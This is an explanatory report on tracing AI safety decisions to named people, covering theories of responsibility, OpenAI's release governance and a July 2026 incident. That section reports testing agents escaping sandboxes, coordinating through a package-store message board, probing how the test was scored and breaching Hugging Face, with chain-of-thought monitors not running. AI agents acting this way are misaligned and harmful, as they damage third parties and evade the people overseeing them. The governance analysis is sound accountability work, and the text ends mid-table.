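# Who decides on AI safety standards: tracing benchmarks, certificates and model releases to named people

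## What it takes to trace a safety decision to a person

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, before they offer them to the public. Many of these tests are safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a scoring rule that measure how dangerous or safe a system is. The larger developers also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules on how to test for severe risks and what must be in place before they train a model further or release it. These frameworks often contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Standards bodies, auditors, legislators and government agencies add rules of their own.

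People write, apply and enforce these rules, but an outsider who looks for those people usually finds a company, a committee or a score. A decision is traceable if an outsider can find out who made it, when, on what evidence and under which rule. An identified person or body is accountable for a decision if they have a duty to explain it to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A decision can be traceable without anyone being accountable for it, and the reverse is also possible. A published memo may show who approved a model while nobody has the standing to question that person, and a chief executive may have to answer to a board for a choice that no one can trace further down the company.

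### Setting a rule, approving under it, enforcing it

Setting a rule means deciding on a benchmark, threshold or standard in advance. Someone chooses which abilities count, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

Approving means letting a particular model go ahead under the rule. It involves two steps, which different people may take. The first is judging whether the model meets the rule, which is largely a technical finding. The second is the release decision, which makes the model available, in full or in part, to users outside its developer. Whoever makes the release decision also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A sign-off is the recorded approval of a decision by a person or body with authority to refuse it, while a signature from someone without that authority is evidence only that they read the document.

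Enforcing a rule means acting when someone breaks it, by halting the release, withdrawing the model, dismissing a manager or fining the company. Setting, approving and enforcing a rule take different powers and can happen years apart. A university group might write a benchmark that a product manager applies and that a regulator later relies on. When one person does all three, the decision is easy to trace but the check is weak, because nobody else has the power to refuse.

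### One release, four people

A person can be "responsible" for a harm in several very different ways. In a hypothetical case, a developer is preparing to release a coding model with a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. Two days before the release, an engineer loosens the filter because it slows the product down. After the release, criminals use the model to write software that locks a hospital's files.

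The engineer bears causal responsibility because the request would have failed with the old filter in place. The head of safeguards bears role responsibility, which comes with a job even if its holder does nothing. That job included checking every late change, and the head of safeguards did not check this one. The chief executive is accountable, having approved the release, and must explain it to a board that can dismiss chief executives. The compliance director is legally liable, having signed a statement to a regulator that the filter worked as tested, because the law in this imaginary country fines whoever signs a false statement. The compliance director may know less about the filter than any of the others.

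Anyone who traces only one of these relations will miss three people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay compensation leaves out much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility. The opposite mistake is to stop at the engineer, because blame tends to fall on the nearest or most junior person.

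### Many hands

A real release may involve hundreds of people, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote about governments and argued that the two usual ways around the problem distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical way places all responsibility on the person at the top, and the collective way places it on everybody. He preferred to assess each official's responsibility separately. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he wrote that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. One official can be more responsible than another, but this does not imply what share of compensation each owes.

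Much depends on how strictly one reads "caused", "ignorance" and "compulsion", because each comes with a familiar excuse. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examined the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in large organisations, where staff can replace one another. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore widened the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

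Thompson treats ignorance similarly. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible; it is enough that the executive should have known such mistakes were probable, for example because staff had strong reasons to finish quickly. Thompson reads "I had no choice" as a claim that the official did not choose the range of options. That narrows what the official can be blamed for, but there may still have been a better option within the range.

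His most practical advice is to describe the outcome narrowly. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, nobody could pin the whole environmental harm on one individual, but investigators have a better chance of finding someone if they ask who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. The same goes for the hospital's locked files. There is no good answer to who let criminals misuse the model, but investigators may be able to name the person who decided not to repeat the misuse tests after the filter changed.

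Organisations have their own reasons to leave names out. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, at least in politics, and that the search for other responsible people often ends there. He also faulted the September 11 commission for sentences in its report such as "Information was not shared", which don't tell readers which office to redesign. One of the commission's chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken the commission apart. Investigators may therefore omit names to preserve agreement among themselves, even if none of them wants to protect the guilty.

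Thompson concedes that his method can leave some of the harm unaccounted for, even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of blame. To cover the remainder, he proposes appointing named overseers in advance, whose duty is to watch how the organisation makes decisions and to correct or report its defects. Because they are named, everyone knows whom to question if they neglect that duty. He says the overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, but admits that these requirements conflict, because such knowledge tends to come from working there for a long time and having friends there.

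### Bugs and scapegoats

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She described four barriers to accountability, according to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who worked with her to revisit the argument for machine learning. One barrier is many hands itself, and another is treating bugs, or software errors, as unavoidable, so that no developer has to answer for them. People also blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Finally, the industry claims ownership of software while denying liability for what the software does.

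People still use her example of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of teaching cases at the University of Texas, applies the four barriers to the case and records that the US Food and Drug Administration later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

Nissenbaum adds to Thompson a set of excuses that work even when few people are involved. A programmer working alone can say that all software has bugs. This excuse is stronger for AI models, because no one writes their answers line by line and developers cannot rule out every bad one. But if a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, somebody judged that rate good enough for release and accepted the remaining risk. Even when the model is blamed for a bad answer, it can still be possible to list everyone who decided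 to put it on sale.

### Someone to answer to

Thompson and Nissenbaum look mainly at those who act. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires all of these elements, though scholars disagree over whether the last is essential. He includes it because the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from voluntarily giving out information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

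A board committee meets this definition if it can summon the head of safeguards, ask about the test results and block the release. A developer that only posts its results on its website does not meet it, because no particular body has received an account and no one has a right to a reply, even though publication makes scrutiny possible. A voluntary audit might also qualify, since Bovens allows the obligation to be self-imposed, provided a bad result can have consequences.

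Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation that behaves openly and well. Companies that call themselves accountable may mean the virtue, but an outsider can check whether the mechanism exists.

Lindberg objects that describing accountability in terms of an actor and a forum blurs it with other constraints on power. He has counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature. His objection has some merit, because Bovens counts a journalist as a forum and bad publicity as a consequence. By that definition, almost any company that follows its press coverage is accountable. For tracing decisions, it seems better to require a forum that can insist on an answer.

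Bovens also sets out four strategies for a forum that faces the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole responsible without identifying anyone, as courts often do. It can call the person at the top to account. It can hold any member answerable for the conduct of all, which he thinks fair only in special settings such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. This last strategy is the fairest but needs the most information. If a committee made the decision, the forum must first establish what each member contributed, which can be hard.

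### A committee that releases what most of its members would refuse

Suppose three people decide on a company's model releases. The company's rule allows a release if and only if the safeguards against misuse are sufficient and the model is secure enough that thieves could not easily copy it. Member A thinks both conditions hold, B doubts only the security, and C doubts only the safeguards.

| | Misuse safeguards sufficient? | Security sufficient? | Release? |
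|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the rule, both conditions pass and it releases the model. If it votes directly on release, it withholds the model, even though no member has made a logical error or changed their mind.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this kind of case central to their account of group decisions. It began as a puzzle about courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes a version in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority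 rejects each ground for it. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks whether a group that reasons together should vote on the premises or on the conclusion, and shows that the ideal of deliberation alone does not settle the question.

Whether a release rule joins its conditions with "and" or "or" determines which voting procedure is more lenient. If a release must meet every condition, voting on each condition separately is never stricter than voting directly on the release, because any majority that favours release accepts every condition. It can be much more lenient. Suppose a committee of three adds a third requirement, such as a working plan for withdrawing the model, and each member doubts a different one of the three. Every requirement then passes by two to one, and the model is released even though all three members would refuse it. Whoever wrote the committee's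 voting procedure helped determine the result, perhaps without ever seeing the model.

Suppose thieves then copy the model. The minutes read "the committee approved the release", which does not distinguish between A, B and C. A record of who favoured release overall would be worse in one respect, because C would appear as a dissenter. The votes on each condition show that A and C judged the security sufficient and B did not. Both votes were necessary, because the condition would have failed if either A or C had voted against it. A forum should therefore question A and C about security, and C's doubts about misuse are no reason to excuse C. If all three had judged the security sufficient, no single vote would have been necessary, and the forum would need Thompson's wider causal test to trace the decision to anyone.

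A decision record is a dated document that states a decision, its evidence, its approvers and any dissent. For a committee like this one, it must show the votes on each condition and the procedure that turned them into a result.

Philosophers dispute whether the committee itself is the responsible agent in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), collective responsibility, unlike personal responsibility, does not attach blame to discrete individuals. Pettit has argued for a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. B and C could both claim to be such members, because they opposed the release and the procedure produced it anyway. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, answer that such conclusions are too quick and result mainly from the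 method used to reach them.

In the example their reply looks right, at least for the theft. Two members made the judgement that failed, knowing how the committee would use it. Pettit's view applies better to the release as a whole, which only A thought justified. Thompson doubts that the question matters much in practice, because a court can fine a company whether or not the company is a moral agent, and in either case individuals will feel the effects and have to carry out the reforms. But he rejects holding *only* the organisation responsible. An outsider can agree with him without deciding whether a company is a moral agent, and can still ask how each member voted.

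### The threshold and the year after

A decision can be harder to trace to a person when it follows a rule than when a committee makes it. Committee members meet in the same room, but one person may write a rule a year or more before another uses it.

Suppose a research team decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks. The team chose 20 after studying the models of the day, which worked alone for a few minutes at a time. A year later, the team's leader has left the company. An evaluation team tests a new model, which solves 18 tasks, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Attackers then use the model for a serious break-in, during which it works for many hours with tools the old models lacked.

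The evaluators can truthfully say that 18 is below the threshold of 20 and that they had no authority to change it. The former leader can say, also truthfully, that the threshold suited the older models and that someone should have revised it. Bovens describes this pattern in public administration, where people often leave before their rules take effect or before their flaws become apparent. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

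Thompson's criteria assign some responsibility here. The evaluators plead a kind of compulsion, but they could have reported that the tasks no longer measured the danger. The leader pleads ignorance, but anyone who sets a threshold in a fast-moving field should expect models to outgrow it. Both faults are minor compared with the break-in. The larger fault is that no one was in charge of the threshold for the year it stood, and if the company never gave anyone that job, there may be no individual to name. There would have been one if the team had named an owner and set a review date on the day it wrote the rule.

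### Six questions

An outsider who wants to trace a safety decision needs answers to six questions.

1. Who set the rule? The answer should include the people who chose the passing mark or the voting procedure, and when they chose it.
2. Who judged that the model met it, and on what evidence?
3. Who approved the decision and so accepted the residual risk?
4. Who could have stopped it? This covers anyone with the authority to refuse or delay.
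5. What record exists, and who outside the organisation can read it?
6. Who answered afterwards, to which forum, and with what consequences?

Who could have stopped a decision is probably the hardest question to answer from documents. Under Thompson's test, omissions count as causes, so a director who knew of a doubtful release and let it pass bears some responsibility for it. But that director won't have signed anything, and can be identified only if the decision record lists everyone who held a veto that day and what each of them had been told.

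## OpenAI: who can approve, delay or stop a release

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sets out who may release a model in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This second version of the rules was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

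Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

### From test results to a recommendation

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Staff first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has decided beforehand which score suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company.

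The SAG decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can first ask for more evidence, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of the model, or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI asks for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so test scores alone do not determine the decision. The SAG therefore cannot excuse its decision by pointing to a score below the threshold, as the evaluators in the earlier example could.

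If the model has reached High, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. The SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI does not define numerically. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. When judging the safeguards, it considers what other developers have already released, and it is supposed to keep its recommendations as undisruptive as possible.

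The SAG also helps write the rules it applies. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model might lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

When the group needs a final decision, its chair makes it, which avoids the voting puzzle described earlier. Outsiders could also trace a recommendation easily if they knew who the chair was, but the framework does not name the chair or the members, and it does not require the group to record dissent.

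### The person who decides

The SAG only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them", decides whether the release goes ahead and accepts the residual risk.

On paper, one person approves each release, either the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the designee's name, so outsiders don't know which person approved any particular model. Altman would still be accountable for his choice of designee.

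Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The SAG can recommend against a release but has no authority to refuse it. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster". A reasonable argument for this is that the group could otherwise block a release by failing to reach a view, without ever having to defend that veto. Responsibility is also easier to trace when one person has to decide. The drawback is that the person who may want the release chooses the people who might advise against it, and can replace them after a year.

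| Step | Who acts | Who that is |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the threat models | Safety Advisory Group | No names in the framework |
| Find that a model has crossed a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | No names in the framework |
| Judge whether the safeguards are adequate | Safety Advisory Group | No names in the framework |
| Release the model and accept the residual risk | Chief executive or a designee | Sam Altman, or someone OpenAI need not name |
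| Review or reverse the decision | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Directors, whose names are public |

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG, together with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it promises to publish test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It does not explicitly promise to record or publish when leadership overrules the group. An employee, unlike an outsider, might notice an overruling by comparing the summary with what the company released.

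Even the people in publicly known roles change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported on a reorganisation of the preparedness team, but OpenAI denied the account.

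### A second framework, which assigns responsibility to companies

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm, for EU purposes. For more detail on release decisions, the new framework refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee decides.

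The newer document is more precise about who can change the rules. The SAG may propose updates, and so may the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI publishes a list of them within 30 days. The company also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. If someone is assigned to reread this record, they could use it to catch an outdated threshold.

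Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one, and the text supports its points. The newer framework has no rule to stop development at the Critical level, makes the use of outside experts optional, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released externally. It also no longer makes the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold or for judging the safeguards. But it goes further in its definition of systemic risk, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the older framework's bar for severe harm. Breaking the newer framework can also bring penalties in California. However, only the older framework, which is voluntary, states the role of the person who decides.

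Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG assesses every release in scope. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, with oversight from the board's safety committee. The post does not amend the framework, and leadership could already decide without the SAG. But if the post describes current practice, an outsider can't assume that the SAG reviewed a model just because OpenAI released it.

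### What the board's committee can stop

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse decisions belongs to the full board. OpenAI's agreements with two state governments describe a much stronger committee.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls its business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have objected but agreed not to in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*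 (2025).

Under both agreements, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can order measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. California must have advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

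Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair named in both agreements. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee in September 2024, it listed Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members.

The agreements leave it unclear whether the SSC must approve each release or can only stop one. The California Attorney General secured a promise that a contract would give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice says the SSC can oversee, review and require measures, but does not mention approval. Required approval would make the SSC's members take a position on every release, which should leave a record, whereas a power only to halt releases would let a model go out without the members acting, possibly with no record.

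The contract should settle this, and OpenAI must give California a copy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority. It also points out that OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

### Two requests for delay

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over its turn away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

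His mention of a "final review" suggests that the SSC routinely looks at models before release, which fits a right to approve releases better than only a power to halt them. The testimony is also good evidence that the committee can slow the company down, but weaker evidence that it could stop a release Altman was determined to make, because by Kolter's account no one has resisted the committee.

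OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the SSC delayed, or why. It might reasonably withhold details of a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a model's name and the length of its delay seem less likely to help them. Without this information, someone harmed by an OpenAI model can't know whether the SSC once had doubts about it, or why its members then approved it.

### Part-time directors on two boards

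The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people for grant-making and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own as of September 2026.

This argument relies on an absence of evidence, and the SSC may be borrowing staff from the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit board decides. If the SSC is understaffed, the nonprofit's directors are therefore partly responsible, because they could have asked for more.

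The coalition's other main complaint is that the same people sit on both boards. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also serve on the company's board, so everyone else who could reverse a release on the nonprofit's behalf also helped run the company releasing the model. OpenAI appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. The overlap has some value, because directors who follow the business closely are better placed to notice a problem. Thompson described this tension between independence and knowledge. Kolter has full access to the company's board meetings but no vote in them, which is close to the role of the named overseer Thompson proposed.

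Under the agreements, a second director was to serve only on the nonprofit board within a year of the restructuring. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found no such director or report as of September 2026, about a month before the restructuring's first anniversary.

OpenAI has said little in reply. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked for details of how it would preserve the nonprofit's independence. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition also gave OpenAI some credit, judging the final arrangement a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

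### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

A board needs accurate information to oversee releases, and OpenAI's directors have disputed whether they had it in the past. Before the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before release. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that the directors learned of this from an employee.

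Toner gave part of this account herself in a 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, where she said that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Bret Taylor, who later became chair, responded to Toner by citing an outside law firm's review, which concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. His response did not address how many of the three additions the joint board had approved.

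A dated list of the joint board's approvals would have settled the question at the meeting. Toner discovered the discrepancy because she had the right to ask and did. Kolter is entitled to more information than she was, but as a part-time chair he still has to know what to ask for.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some work on the model. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had also paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which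 trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra Critical. The company had not given any model that designation before. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers.

The announcement reads "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Under the framework, the SAG should have made that judgement, and Altman or his designee should have decided on the release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* names Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, as the two people quoted on the August pause. Glaese said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements. Both can evidently explain the pause, but this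 doesn't show that either ordered it.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rules. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote there that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without making that update, and improvised the model's safeguards when it needed them.

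OpenAI's best defence is probably that the framework doesn't say where OpenAI must specify the safeguards. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, and OpenAI worded the promised update as an expectation. This defence may meet the rule as worded, but the purpose of writing a standard in advance is to stop people from fitting it to a model they already want to release. If OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra while preparing to release it, who wrote the standard matters as much as who approved the release, because the same small group may have done both within weeks.

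The rewriting continued after the release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

That same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI also mentioned the decision in the November post on managing risk.

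Under the rules, this outcome could have come about in at least three ways. The SAG could have found the safeguards inadequate, and Altman or his designee could have accepted its advice. Leadership could have decided alone, for safety or any other reason. Or the SSC could have used its power to halt a release.

The test results would have given the SAG grounds to object. For models with High or Critical capabilities, OpenAI has to consider harm that a model might cause on its own initiative as well as misuse by people. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and these results would undermine that argument. The SAG would not have had to object, however, because OpenAI may rely on other protections, such as close monitoring or restricted access to tools.

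Press coverage attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company, so an outsider cannot tell which of the three happened. If the SSC stopped the release over management's objections, that would be the best evidence so far that its veto works. If Altman shelved the model himself, he was cautious in this case, but the committee's power remains untested.

### Answering to the states

The attorneys general come closest to being an outside body that OpenAI answers to for these decisions. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, senior members of the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The office can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court. Elizabeth Kim signed the memorandum for the state, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed it for OpenAI.

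In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. No court has yet tested that allegation. OpenAI said that it takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

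The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100". This is Bovens's first strategy, holding the organisation responsible as a whole. The Does are placeholders for defendants whose names the state doesn't yet know. To name them, the state would need the internal records that show who decided what.

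## The Hugging Face breach: decisions taken during testing

OpenAI's release procedure starts when test results reach the Safety Advisory Group, after people at the company have already decided how to run the tests. In July 2026 those decisions had serious consequences. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the choices that mattered were how to test it, how closely to watch it and when to stop.

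OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

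### From May to July

The first warning came during training. On 12 May an agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, "an internal team" at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access the company had not allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

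On 26 June agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have thought the problem was odd but contained, since responders did not find evidence of the administrator access until 5 July. OpenAI identifies the advisers only by role and does not give their reasons. Since they gave advice, someone else could presumably decide, but OpenAI does not say who that was or whether anyone made a decision.

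The agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found an administrator account they had not authorised, and took the system offline. By 6 July they had a rebuilt version running. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board. OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

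That phrase has the same fault as "Information was not shared", which Thompson criticised in the September 11 commission's report. Responders had recognised the message board eight days before the security incident, and another team had seen it in May. Either someone failed to pass this on or a leader heard it and missed its importance. A reader cannot tell which failure occurred, and the two call for different remedies.

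Cyber evaluations started again on 7 July. OpenAI writes only that they "resumed", but the web version of the outside investigation, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adds that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments". Neither report gives the approver's name or role, or describes what they knew. Researchers then launched ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

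This approval is the closest thing to a sign-off in the sequence. Whoever gave it accepted the risk that agents would break out again, two days after responders had found agents in control of an internal system. The approver might say they didn't expect another escape, because staff had closed the route they knew about. Under Thompson's test, that excuse fails if the approver should have known another escape was probable. The excuse is weakened by what responders learned on 27 June and by an OpenAI employee's later admission, quoted by Not For Private Gain, that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

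### The monitors that did not run

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers can run automated monitors that check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Monitors could have found many such signs in this case, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined it anyway.

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents. But the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's post accompanying the technical report. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It has expanded the system since then, so the earlier version might have done less well.

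OpenAI does not say when this gap arose or name anyone responsible for it. Perhaps nobody chose to leave it. Staff may have built monitors for training and coding without anyone being assigned to check whether the monitors also covered dangerous tests.

### Learning of the attack from its victim

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in three days later. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

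On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders back to Artifactory. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already revoked two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail in OpenAI's first public presentation of the events. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

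The table lists the closest identification that either report gives for each decision.

| Date | Decision | Who made it, according to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | How to respond to the first sightings | A team, without its name |
| 27 June | Advise that the run could continue | A role: on-call response staff |
| 27 June | Let the run continue | Nobody |
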